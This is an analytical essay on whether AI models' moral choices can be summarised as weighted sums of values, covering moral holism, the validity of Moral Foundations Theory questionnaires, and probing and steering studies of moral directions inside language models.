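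People can also refuse to trade two values without thinking either is infinitely important. Suppose a town can afford to repair either a clinic or an ancient shrine, but not both, and someone thinks neither choice is better. If the two options had equal totals, adding one bed to the clinic would make repairing it the better choice. But the person may still think neither is better, and then no pair of totals can represent their view.

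Keeling mentions two ways to accommodate such cases. One is to add up only reasons that can be compared. The other, which comes from the philosopher John Broome, is to accept that a reason's weight may be less precise than a number. For example, the weight on care could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with sanctity taking the rest, and one option would be better only if it won at every weight in that range. Suppose the clinic scores 0.8 on care and 0.3 on sanctity, and the shrine scores 0.3 and 0.8. The shrine wins by 0.60 to 0.50 when care's weight is 0.4, and the clinic wins by the same margin when it is 0.6. Raising the clinic's care score to 0.85 raises its totals to 0.52 and 0.63, but the shrine still wins when care's weight is 0.4, so neither option is better. This approach adds little work for the auditor, who needs two numbers for each dimension instead of one.

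### Would a better list restore the sum?

Defenders of adding often reply that their critics have listed the wrong attributes. Take a view associated with Kant, that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Schwarz responds that what matters is whether people get what they deserve. With weights of 4 on virtue and 2 on desert, the sum works:

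| Person | Virtuous? | Gets what they deserve? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing happiness with desert does not make the list of values longer. Schwarz treats additivity as a rule for describing values, so if the values on a list don't add up, we should revise the list. No judgment could then refute additivity, so the question is how long the list becomes.

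Defenders of adding also have a simple reply to one of Keeling's examples. A bomb will destroy all life on Earth if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. Both are up, and two villains who don't know about each other each plan to flip one. We should panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but not if both do. No weights on the villains' success fit this, because if each success is enough reason to panic on its own, the two must add up to enough as well. But defenders can say that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, which replaces the two attributes, one for each villain's success, with a single one.

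In both examples the list stays short because the difficult step is assigning the scores rather than the weights. Someone has to work out what a person deserves or what the switches will do. An auditor who scores "desert" by hand supplies some of the moral judgment that the vector is meant to describe, and those scores might differ from the ones the model would give.

Keeling raises another problem that new attributes don't solve. In Keeling's version of the additive model, a factor scores 1 if present and −1 if absent, and one ought to act if the weighted total is above zero. No weights can make each of two reasons sufficient on its own, because the totals with only one reason present are w1 − w2 and w2 − w1, which can't both be positive. If a total of exactly zero is enough, the model can make each reason sufficient, but it can't make both necessary. Keeling argues that no plausible modification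 avoids this dilemma. But an auditor who only wants to describe choices can avoid it by scoring absent factors as 0 and requiring the total to reach a threshold. With a threshold of 3, two reasons of weight 4 are each sufficient, while two reasons of weight 2 are sufficient only together.

The list of attributes grows much faster if each one has to include everything that could affect its force. Some philosophers say that the full reason against an act is "it is a lie, nobody agreed to a game of bluffing, no murderer is asking", and so on, rather than just "it is a lie". With five such conditions, each either met or not, there are up to 32 versions of lying. Critics object that reasons this specific would seldom occur twice. Their weights would then be of little use to an auditor, who can use a weight to predict new choices only if its attribute occurs again.

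### Defaults and duties

Another reply is to keep the simple attributes and list the exceptions separately. Dancy himself allows that pain may be bad by default, so that only the cases where it isn't bad need further explanation. Mark Lance and Margaret Little similarly hold that lying is wrong under normal conditions, which exclude a murderer at the door or a game where deception is part of the fun.

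The description can still be fairly short, since six attributes with three exceptions each need only six weights and eighteen exceptions, which fit on a page. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that wise people could judge new cases reliably only if reasons, and the considerations that defeat them, were finite in number and worked in regular ways. But a finite list can be very long, especially if exceptions have exceptions of their own. Bluffing is fine in poker, for example, but perhaps not against someone who hasn't understood the rules. The weights also describe the judge only under normal conditions, which the auditor has to specify, so adding them up no longer covers every case.

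In 1930, W. D. Ross proposed a shorter list of about seven duties: keeping promises, gratitude, repairing wrongs, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not causing harm. Each duty always counts in the same direction, but another can be more important in a particular case. Ross gave the duties no weights and had no formula for deciding when one outweighs another. An auditor could use the list to say what a model should treat as a reason, but not to predict whether the nurse gives the painkiller, because care and authority favor opposite choices and knowing only their directions isn't enough to tell which will prevail.

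### When the misfit is good judgment

If holism is right, a good moral judge's choices may not fit an additive model of care, fairness and authority. For example, the hospital model obeyed just orders and refused unjust ones. Its choices violated preferential independence, but most people would want a nurse to do the same. An additive summary would misdescribe both the model and the nurse, and an auditor who treated every departure from the sum as an error would penalize them for correctly refusing unjust orders.

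A good judge could still follow a pattern that someone can write down. Kant arguably thought that happiness counts in favour of an act when, and only when, it is consistent with the moral law. This view is holistic, but its rule is simple. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such rules would be "cosmic accidents". Selim Berker worries instead that if no finite rule describes how reasons combine, it is hard to explain what it means for a reason to count in favour of anything. Berker's argument gives some support to looking for a rule, but the rule need not be a sum.

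Some interactions between moral considerations look like bias rather than wisdom. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, players gave characters they already favoured the benefit of the doubt about jaywalking. To tell this apart from the nurse's refusal, an auditor has to ask whether the context justifies the change. An unjust order is a good reason to disobey, but being an athlete is no evidence that someone was crossing legally.

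## Are the moral foundations the right dimensions?

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the original five moral foundations in 2004, based on a review of research in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology rather than a statistical analysis. They wanted a list that could make sense of moral rules around the world, including those that a theory based only on harm and fairness has trouble explaining. In one study in India, for example, Brahmins considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death.

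In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues list the five criteria that the theory's developers later adopted for deciding what counts as a foundation. People should express the concern when they judge others, react to violations automatically and with feeling, and do both in many cultures. There should also be evidence that humans are born prepared to learn the concern, and an existing evolutionary explanation for it. A concern could meet all five criteria and still have little influence on anyone's choices, so an auditor can't rely on the criteria to decide which attributes belong in a formula for predicting choices.

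### Measuring the foundations

*Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) measures each foundation with six scored questions, 30 in all. In half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel, is to their judgments of right and wrong. In the other half, they rate how far they agree with a statement, such as "I am proud of my country's history". The answers add up to a score from 0 to 30 for each foundation. The average scores for politically moderate Americans look very much like a moral weight vector: 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for sanctity.

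The questionnaire became popular partly because its scores correlate with people's politics. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009), American liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally.

In 2015, Scott Clifford and colleagues instead wrote short vignettes in which somebody violates one foundation, and asked people how wrong the behaviour was. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* reports that they kept the sentence structure and complexity similar and avoided mentioning particular social groups. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In a sanctity vignette, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. In a few vignettes,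 the person only breaks a convention, for example by refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

In the 2023 revision, Atari and colleagues accepted the criticism that the theory had neglected equality. They replaced fairness with two foundations, equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit). They wrote 116 new statements and, after several rounds of testing, kept six for each of the six foundations. They also dropped the relevance questions, which had made the scores less consistent.

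Equality and proportionality, the two halves of fairness, are only weakly correlated on average. Across 19 countries, the correlation between people's scores on the two averaged .21, ranging from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that liberals scored higher on equality and conservatives on proportionality. An auditor who finds that a model gives fairness a high weight therefore still has to find out whether that reflects equality or proportionality.

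### Do people's answers fall into five groups?

Factor analysis is the standard way to check a list like this. Suppose people who value compassion also tend to say that everyone should comfort those in distress, but neither answer helps much in predicting their views on obedience. A factor analyst would explain this pattern with two hidden variables, or factors, one that influences the answers on compassion and comfort and another that influences the answers on obedience.

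In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide beforehand which questions belong to which factor, then check how well that grouping reproduces the correlations in the answers. A common measure of success is the comparative fit index (CFI). It is 0 if the grouping does no better than assuming that all the answers are unrelated, and 1 if the fit is as good as possible. Researchers usually want at least .95. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, collected results for the original questionnaire and added their own:

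| Sample | People | CFI with five foundations |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, national sample | 3,994 | .829 |
| United States, online | 26,014 | .824 |
| Finland, national sample | 874 | .749 |
| United Kingdom (Zakharin and Bates) | 2,039 | .724 |
| South Korea, students | 478 | .681 |
| Sweden, students | 540 | .679 |

Five factors usually fit better than one or two, but none of these results is close to .95. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, finds limited evidence for the five-factor structure outside Western countries. In a study of 27 countries, the five-factor model failed to converge, meaning the software could not reach a solution.

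Haidt has blamed some unfavourable results on poor measurement. On the website for his book The Righteous Mind, he replied to a paper that had measured each foundation with only two questions. He argued that such short scales would make the foundations look unstable over time even if they were stable, and said he would not endorse a version with fewer than 20 questions. The objection to that paper is fair, but it doesn't explain the results in the table, which come from the full questionnaire, or those of the 27-country study, which used 20 questions.

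A better defence is that the two question formats lowered the five-factor model's fit. Someone who tends to call everything relevant will give similar answers to all fifteen relevance questions, whichever foundation they belong to. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed five samples totalling 464,229 people and found that the fit improved greatly once the model allowed for the two formats. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* used only relevance questions and found support for the five factors in data from 30 societies, with a CFI of .94 in both Western and non-Western countries.

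The format explains only part of the problem. When Zakharin and Bates allowed for it in their British data, the CFI rose from .724 to .839. To get above .95, they had to divide loyalty into loyalty to country and loyalty to family and community, and separate purity (avoiding what is disgusting or unnatural) from sanctity (chastity and God's approval). They also added factors for political leaning and for a general tendency to give high answers, among others. The final model has 232 free parameters instead of 100. It fitted three other, mostly Western samples well, but its CFI was slightly below .95 among 452 Chinese students, at .932.

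The regrouping moves a question that an auditor might well borrow, about whether people would, as soldiers, obey an officer's orders even if they disagreed. The original questionnaire counts this towards authority, but the new analysis groups it with loyalty to country. A test that used obedience to military orders to estimate a model's authority weight might therefore be measuring loyalty to country instead.

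### Can scores be compared between groups?

A German and an American who are equally loyal to their countries might still answer "I am proud of my country's history" differently. Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of a concern give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers check in stages that the same questions belong to the same factor in every group, that each question is as strongly related to its factor in one group as in another, and that people with equal concern give the same average answer to each question. If the last condition fails, a difference between two groups' scores may come from the questions instead of from their values.

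The original questionnaire failed tests of this kind between Iran and the United States, and between Black and White Americans. The revised one does better. Atari and colleagues gave it to 3,902 people in 19 countries and got a CFI of .979 when they analysed everyone together. When they treated each country as a separate group, it fell to .896, which they still regard as a good fit. They also measured how often a question's average answer differed between countries for people with the same level of concern, and treated 25% as the limit. The rate was 5.3% for care, 24.6% for loyalty and 39.5% for purity, so they advise caution in comparing countries on purity.

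Other researchers have since tested the revised questionnaire. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) reports an excellent fit for the six foundations among 1,099 people. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, also found six distinct foundations among 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana, but only weak support for sorting them into two broader groups, one about protecting individuals and the other about binding people into communities. An auditor who wanted to shorten the vector from six numbers to two would need that grouping to hold.

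Comparing a model's scores with people's requires invariance, meaning that the questionnaire measures the same thing in both, and this condition is hard to meet. A language model has no country, so when it rates its pride in "my country's history", the answer can't mean what it would mean from a person. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing the model on choices between actions, but then the human questionnaire scores are no longer a suitable benchmark.

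### Harm, oddness and cooperation

Some critics reject the theory as well as the questionnaire. The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that perceived harm underlies all moral judgment, and that an act seems wrong to people to the extent that they see someone intentionally hurting a vulnerable victim. On their account, people who condemn disloyalty or blasphemy also see a victim, such as the nation or the sinner's own soul.

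If Schein and Gray are right, and the same is true of models, the weighted sum has only one weight, on perceived harm. An apparent high weight on authority would be a belief that disobedience hurts people. Two models could disagree about the nurse and the painkiller because one expects broken protocols to endanger future patients and the other doesn't. An auditor could test this by stating in the case that nobody else will be affected. If the model's preference for following protocol disappears, it probably came from a concern about harm.

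Defenders of the foundations reply that people condemn some acts even when nobody gets hurt. In one of Haidt's best-known examples, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. Schein and Gray answer that people may perceive a victim even when the story says there isn't one. That answer is convincing only if researchers can measure perceived harm separately from wrongness, because people who call an act harmful may just mean that it is wrong.

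Gray and Jonathan Keeney (not the decision theorist Ralph Keeney) made a more practical objection in 2015. They found that the purity stories in some well-known experiments were stranger and less serious than the harm stories, so people might have responded to the strangeness rather than to the foundation. The frozen chicken vignette has the same problem, because the behaviour in it is far more unusual than copying a classmate's exam answers, which is what a student does in one of the fairness vignettes.

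Researchers can deal with this by measuring oddness. McCurrie, Crone and colleagues (2018), in *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, had 322 Americans and 253 Australians rate videos of immoral behaviour on several measures, including how weird or uncommon each act was, and kept 69 of the videos. An auditor could include ratings of oddness and severity as attributes, so that the sanctity weight doesn't absorb their effects.

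The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry proposes a different list. He thinks morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and identifies seven: helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. According to Zakharin and Bates, Curry and colleagues argue that Moral Foundations Theory omits some moral domains, such as heroism, and merges others that should be separate. They also argue that neither purity nor care is a moral domain in its own right.

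The Turkish study compared questionnaires based on the two theories. The revised foundations explained more of the variation in the other psychological measures. But when people made decisions with real incentives, Curry's questionnaire better predicted how generous and cooperative they were. The tasks were about cooperation, which may have given Curry's questionnaire an advantage. Still, an auditor needs to predict behaviour, and the foundations were only weakly related to it. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* similarly found that both questionnaires were poor predictors of people's everyday behaviour.

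### Relevance is not a rate of exchange

These predictions may be weak partly because the questionnaires don't measure trade-offs. *Future of nature, our future* uses the original relevance scale, on which people give the top rating to a consideration that is one of the most important in their moral judgments. A person can give that rating to all fifteen considerations.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both score 25 for care and 20 for authority. Ana would break a hospital rule to spare a patient an hour of pain, while Ben would break it only to save a life. They can still get the same scores because neither of them had to say how much pain would justify breaking a rule. In the formula, the ratio of care weight to authority weight is much larger for Ana than for Ben. Dividing each score by the total to get weights that add up to 1 would give them both the same ratio.

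The vignettes come a little closer, because people rate specific acts. Someone who rates mocking an amputee as 4 and ignoring a father's orders as 2 evidently considers the mockery worse. But the ratings don't show how many acts of disobedience would be as bad as one act of mockery, or what the person would do if they could prevent the mockery only by disobeying.

Factor analysis can't fill this gap either, because it describes how people differ. If everyone gave honesty the same large weight, honesty would affect many of their choices, but there would be no differences for a factor to explain. An auditor who took the dimensions from a factor analysis could leave out a value because every model shares it.

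### Do models divide morality as people do?

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six companies rate 116 of Clifford's vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), then compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently, with the largest gap on loyalty.

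Most models rated the vignettes that only break a convention about 0 on average. This suggests they don't condemn everything unusual, although a vignette about keeping an old phone is a mild test of that. The exceptions were the models from Meta and xAI, which rated these vignettes at least as harshly as people did.

The models' ratings only partly followed the human pattern. Models that were harsh about one of loyalty, authority and sanctity tended to be harsh about the other two, as the theory predicts for people. But care, which the theory groups with fairness, was not strongly correlated with it and was instead correlated with authority and sanctity. Kirgis suggests that every company trains its models to avoid toxic output, whatever other values the models have.

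Kirgis then used principal component analysis, which first finds the direction along which the models' ratings differ most, next the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component mainly reflected loyalty. The second separated models that were stricter about sanctity from models that were stricter about fairness and liberty. Neither component matches a single foundation exactly, but both are easy to describe in terms of the foundations.

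The first component may reflect how much a model values honesty rather than loyalty. Kirgis suggests that the loyalty vignettes often set loyalty against honesty, which companies deliberately train into their models. Honesty isn't one of the foundations, so a model that cares strongly about it would appear to care little about loyalty. This is the missing-attribute problem again, and it would affect the dimension on which the models differ most.

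Components can also reflect properties of models unrelated to their values. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a standard factor analysis of ability test scores is often little more than a measure of model size. The same could happen with moral judgments. Kirgis found that models from the same company cluster together and that larger ones tend to move in the same direction, so 21 models provide much less independent evidence than 21 randomly chosen people would.

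### Dimensions built from models

Researchers can also derive the dimensions from what models write. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, used language models to extract the values expressed in a large collection of model-written text. They then measured those values in 33 models, each under 21 prompts that encouraged particular values. Grouping the values that rose and fell together gave five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

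They compared this system with Schwartz's ten basic values and with the four broader groups he sorts them into. RMSEA in the table is another measure of fit, and lower is better. The last column shows how often each system predicted which of two models would score as safer.

| Value system | CFI | RMSEA | Safety predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues' five factors | .68 | .12 | 87% |
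| Schwartz's four groups | .56 | .10 | 81% |
| Schwartz's ten values | .23 | .11 | 74% |

The new system has the best CFI and the best predictions, but its RMSEA is slightly worse and its CFI is far below .95. The comparison also favours the new system, because Ye and colleagues chose the individual values for it and removed some that blurred the pattern, then used a language-processing model to sort the same values into Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. The prompts also told models to adopt certain values, so the factors may partly reflect what models have learned about which values go together in people.

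The most important difference for a moral audit is that this system puts empathy and equity in the same factor, social responsibility. That makes sense if models that express more of one usually express more of the other. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model would sacrifice fairness to relieve suffering needs to measure them separately.

The dimensions such an analysis finds also depend on the features it starts with. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied records of 80 models working on tasks such as programming and research. They started with 318 features of how the models acted and wrote, and found six factors: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. None is a moral value, because the features were things like how often a model states a plan. Even "responsible" refers to a writing style that often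 uses words like "we", "you" and "please", though an auditor who read only the label could easily mistake it for a virtue.

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to identify the values that the company's Claude models expressed in about 300,000 real conversations. They found 3,307 distinct values and sorted them into five broad groups: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. The most common values included helpfulness, professionalism, transparency and clarity. Many others, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice, appeared mainly in particular contexts.

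Moral foundations would capture only a small part of the 3,307 values. A model that gives a patient a blunt answer may be choosing clarity over kindness, but a vector without a weight for clarity would record only a low weight on care. But the count depends on how finely one divides values, and a vector with thousands of weights would not work as a summary because nobody could take it in. An auditor would also need about 50,000 to 66,000 observations to fit it, at Dawes's 15 or 20 per weight.

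How often a model expresses a value also doesn't show how much weight the model gives it. Claude may express professionalism constantly because people keep asking for help with work, but give it up as soon as it conflicts with something else. Preventing a death rarely comes up, but it may outweigh everything else when it does.

### Would another list change the verdict?

Sometimes a different list changes only the labels. Suppose an auditor replaces care and fairness with their average, called "concern for others", and half the difference between them, called "mercy over fairness". With weights of 0.5 on care and 0.2 on fairness, the formula becomes

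0.5 × care + 0.2 × fairness = 0.7 × concern for others + 0.3 × mercy over fairness

The two sides are equal for every option, so the forecasts are identical even though the weights look different. Similarly, factor analysts rotate factors to make them easier to interpret, which doesn't affect how well the factors fit.

The verdict can change when the new list has fewer dimensions. In the first nurse and painkiller example, the weights were 0.5 for care, 0.2 for fairness and 0.3 for authority, and giving the drug won by 0.56 to 0.44. If another model has weights of 0.2 for care, 0.5 for fairness and 0.3 for authority, waiting wins by 0.59 to 0.41. An auditor who merged care and fairness into "concern for others" would give both models 0.7 for that and 0.3 for authority, and would report that they had the same values.

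An ambiguous dimension can lead two auditors to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model divides bonuses between a hard-working employee and a less productive one, and rewards them by contribution in eight cases out of ten. An auditor who takes fairness to mean equal shares will conclude that the model usually chooses the unfair option, while one who takes it to mean reward for merit will conclude the opposite. With separate scores for equality and proportionality, both auditors would report the same preference.

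Studies disagree about whether larger models are closer to people in their moral judgments, so an auditor's conclusion could depend on which study they had read. Takemoto, using the nine factors of the Moral Machine, found that larger models were closer. Kirgis, using the moral foundations, found that almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from people. The different lists of dimensions may not fully explain the conflict, because the studies also differed in their models, human samples and tasks, with one using choices and the other ratings.

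## What have probing and steering found inside models?

A probe can show that a model registers a moral concern such as care, and at best it can measure the level of care, u. It can't measure w, the weight the model gives to care, which is what an auditor wants to know.

In the example of the nurse and the painkiller, swapping the weights on care and authority changed the forecast from giving the drug to waiting. Two models with those different weights could represent the options identically, so probes for care and authority would give the same readings in both. A probe also can't reveal whether a weight is positive or negative, because a model trained to hurt people would have to recognise suffering as reliably as one trained to relieve it.

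Researchers have mostly built moral probes and steering directions from texts about a concern rather than from choices in which two concerns compete. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on choices, but it seemed to pick up an overall score for each option, with no sign of separate weights.

### Can models tell the moral foundations apart?

Reblitz-Richardson studied three base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. For every foundation, the probes distinguished moral sentences from neutral ones with 100% accuracy in at least one layer. However, each foundation had 16 test sentences, and a perfect score on so few is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

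The angles between the six directions are more informative. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosines would be close to 1 if a model had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if it had six unrelated detectors. In the smallest model, the average cosine was 0.26, so the directions are distinct but have something in common.

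Reblitz-Richardson built probes for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic in the same way, to check whether any six concepts would give a similar result. The average cosine between these probes' directions was only 0.013. The moral directions could still share emotional charge rather than moral content, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than their neutral counterparts. Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the test that would separate these two explanations.

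This comparison depends on pairing each sentence with its own neutral version. When Reblitz-Richardson compared non-moral concepts with a single pool of neutral sentences, the concepts' average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for moral concepts. An auditor who skipped the pairing could find a "common core" in almost any set of concepts.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions in a wider range of models. They studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, along with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow instructions. To get a direction for care, they averaged the activations for about 200 one-sentence stories in which someone violates care, then subtracted the average for stories in which someone only breaks a social convention. They tested the directions on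 Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, and for all five foundations, posts about a foundation tended to score higher on its direction than non-moral baseline posts.

The differences were modest. In the median base model, a randomly chosen post about authority scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline post about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For loyalty the figure is 56%. Both figures come from the layer where the separation was clearest.

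The directions appear early in training. Reblitz-Richardson tracked one model over its first 36,000 training steps. The average cosine between the foundations' directions rose from 0.06 to 0.34 by step 5,000, then fell to 0.29 as the directions became more distinct. Learning to predict text is evidently enough to produce them, so finding a care direction in a finished assistant is not evidence that its developer taught it to care about people.

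Further training changes the directions differently in different models. Yu and colleagues found that instruction tuning made care easier to detect in Llama-3.1-8B, sanctity easier to detect in Mistral-7B, and all five foundations harder to detect in Qwen2.5-7B. A foundation can become harder to detect in a layer and still have the same effect on what the model chooses, so the Qwen result doesn't show that tuning made the model less moral.

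The moral foundation that is easiest to detect in a model also need not be the one that carries the most weight in its judgments. Authority was the easiest to detect in the base models and loyalty the hardest. Yet the six models that Oliver and colleagues tested judged violations of authority more leniently than violations of care or fairness. Those were different models, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support treating detectability as a measure of weight.

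Yu and colleagues also argue that separate directions favour theories with several moral concerns over Schein and Gray's view that all moral judgment is about harm. That conclusion seems premature. A model could judge every act by the harm it expects and still represent a story about a disobedient soldier differently from one about a frozen chicken, because the stories are about different things. Schein and Gray's theory is about what makes an act seem wrong, so a direction that distinguishes topics doesn't test it.

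### Do the directions form the groups that psychologists expect?

An auditor might be able to reduce the six weights to two, one for care, fairness and liberty and another for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the theory's two groups of foundations, but the test was weak. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the theory's split had a one in ten chance of fitting best by luck. It never ranked higher than fourth in any layer of the smallest model. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. Reblitz-Richardson also used an algorithm to cluster the largest model's activations for moral sentences without using the foundation labels, and the clusters barely matched the foundations.

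The 14 models that Yu and colleagues studied had a different arrangement. Loyalty and authority were close together in all of them, but fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was far from the other values in 12. The researchers suggest that rewarding compliance during training may have drawn fairness, loyalty and authority together.

Abootorabi and colleagues found a slight tendency for the moral foundations to fall into two groups. With four of their seven methods for building steering directions, cosines between directions in the same group were about 0.04 to 0.10 higher than cosines between directions in different groups. However, they used the revised foundations, in which proportionality belongs with loyalty, authority and purity, so they tested a different grouping.

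The closeness of loyalty and authority matters to an auditor because it makes the two hard to separate by intervening on a model. If their directions nearly coincide, pushing a model along the loyalty direction also pushes it along the authority direction, and the auditor can't tell which one changed the model's answer.

### What sets the directions off?

A direction named after one thing can represent a mixture of things. Yu and colleagues broke down the foundation directions using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a list of tens of thousands. For each foundation, they picked the ten features whose directions were closest to the foundation's own. They collected the web texts that activated each feature most strongly, had GPT-5.1 describe what those texts had in common, and asked five people to check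 the descriptions.

Some features were narrower versions of the foundation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, care had separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Others were only loosely related to the foundation. The features near authority included ones for company hierarchies, official guidelines, polite explanations by experts, and job titles such as "assistant professor". One feature near fairness responded to discussions of how strong the evidence in a medical study is. The researchers found no convincing features for loyalty, which they attributed to the limited number of texts.

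A model needs to know about job titles to predict text, but an assistant professor's title has little to do with whether a nurse should wait for approval. If an auditor's probe for authority responds partly to titles and guidelines, a high reading may mean only that the text is set in an institution.

Readings on different kinds of text are also hard to compare. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on plain sentences and tested them on short stories about dilemmas. With the cutoff learned from the sentences, the authority and loyalty probes did little better than chance on the stories. But the same directions gave the moral text a higher score than its neutral counterpart in more than 95% of pairs. The directions carried over but the scale shifted, so a reading of 0.7 on a plain sentence isn't equivalent to 0.7 on a story. An auditor who wanted to use probe readings as the u's in a weighted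 sum would have to recalibrate them for each kind of text.

### What does a dilemma look like inside a model?

If a model treated a conflict between care and authority as some care plus some authority, we might expect it to represent the conflict as a mixture of its care and authority directions. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations, and trained a new probe for each pair to distinguish its dilemmas from matched neutral sentences. Each probe gave a direction for that type of dilemma.

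All mixtures of the care and authority directions form a plane. The table shows what share of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with planes made from foundations that the dilemma didn't involve. The share is the squared length of the part in the plane, when the whole direction has length 1.

| Model | Its own two foundations | Two other foundations |
|---|---|---|
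| OLMo-2 1B | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 11.8% | 4.5% |

Only about 0.1% of a random direction would lie in the plane, so the dilemmas are clearly related to their foundations. But nearly nine tenths of each dilemma's direction lies outside it, and adding the other four foundations accounts for little of the rest. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remainder represents the conflict itself, such as the tension between two claims. If so, the model represents a dilemma as more than the sum of its foundations, which seems like evidence against additive weights.

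It is weak evidence, partly because the directions are noisy. Each foundation probe learned 2,049 numbers from 64 sentences, and each dilemma probe learned as many from only 32. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the foundation probes on resampled sentences, the new directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the originals. If a measured dilemma direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, only 0.8 squared, or 64%, of it lies along the true direction. Noise in the two foundation directions lowers the share further, so even a dilemma that was a mixture of its foundations would score far below 100%.

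Reblitz-Richardson also computed a second set of foundation directions in the largest model, using five of Clifford and colleagues' vignettes for each foundation. The care direction from the vignettes had a cosine of 0.19 with the care direction from the original sentences, and the cosines for the other foundations ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. These are higher than chance, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that the directions are real. But by the measure in the table, which squares the cosine, one care direction accounts for less than 4% of the other, while the foundations account for 12% of a dilemma. Since two attempts to measure care overlap so little, the 12% share can hardly show that dilemmas contain something beyond the foundations.

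Writing style probably accounts for some of the remainder. The foundation sentences were plain statements, while the dilemmas were short narratives. When Reblitz-Richardson sorted all 21 directions by similarity, the six foundations fell into one cluster and the dilemmas into another. Removing everything outside the space of the six foundations eliminated this division, and foundations then grouped with related dilemmas.

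Even perfect measurements wouldn't show whether the model decides by adding up weighted values, because these probes separate dilemmas from neutral text and the model never makes a choice. In the nurse example, the text describes a nurse who has already given the drug. A model could represent this text with features for hospitals, storytelling and conflict, and still apply fixed weights to care and authority when asked what the nurse should do. Or it could represent the dilemma as an exact mixture of care and authority, then decide by a rule with many exceptions.

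The same problem affects a result that looks more like a weight. Within the plane, the two foundations contributed almost equally in 14 of the 15 types of dilemma. This doesn't show that the model weighs them equally, because a dilemma between care and authority mentions both, and a model that always put care first would still have to register both to understand the story. Reblitz-Richardson similarly reads the balance as a sign that the model represents the conflict before resolving it.

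### What does steering add?

Unlike probing, steering can show that a direction affects what a model does. Yu and colleagues added each foundation's direction to the activations of all 14 models at seven strengths, from −20% to +20% of an activation's usual size. At each strength, each model rated statements from the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and the researchers measured how its average rating for that foundation changed.

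In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating changed almost linearly with the strength of the steering, so steering twice as hard moved it about twice as far. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the rating. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models the researchers checked, so the models weren't simply breaking down.

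The figure of 68 partly reflects how they chose which layer to steer. They tried every layer, discarded those where the response was not close to a straight line or went in the wrong direction, and reported the steepest of the rest. The count of 68 out of 70 therefore shows only that at least one layer passed this test in each of those 68 cases, and most layers may not have. A small push also tends to produce a straight line whatever the model is doing, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch.

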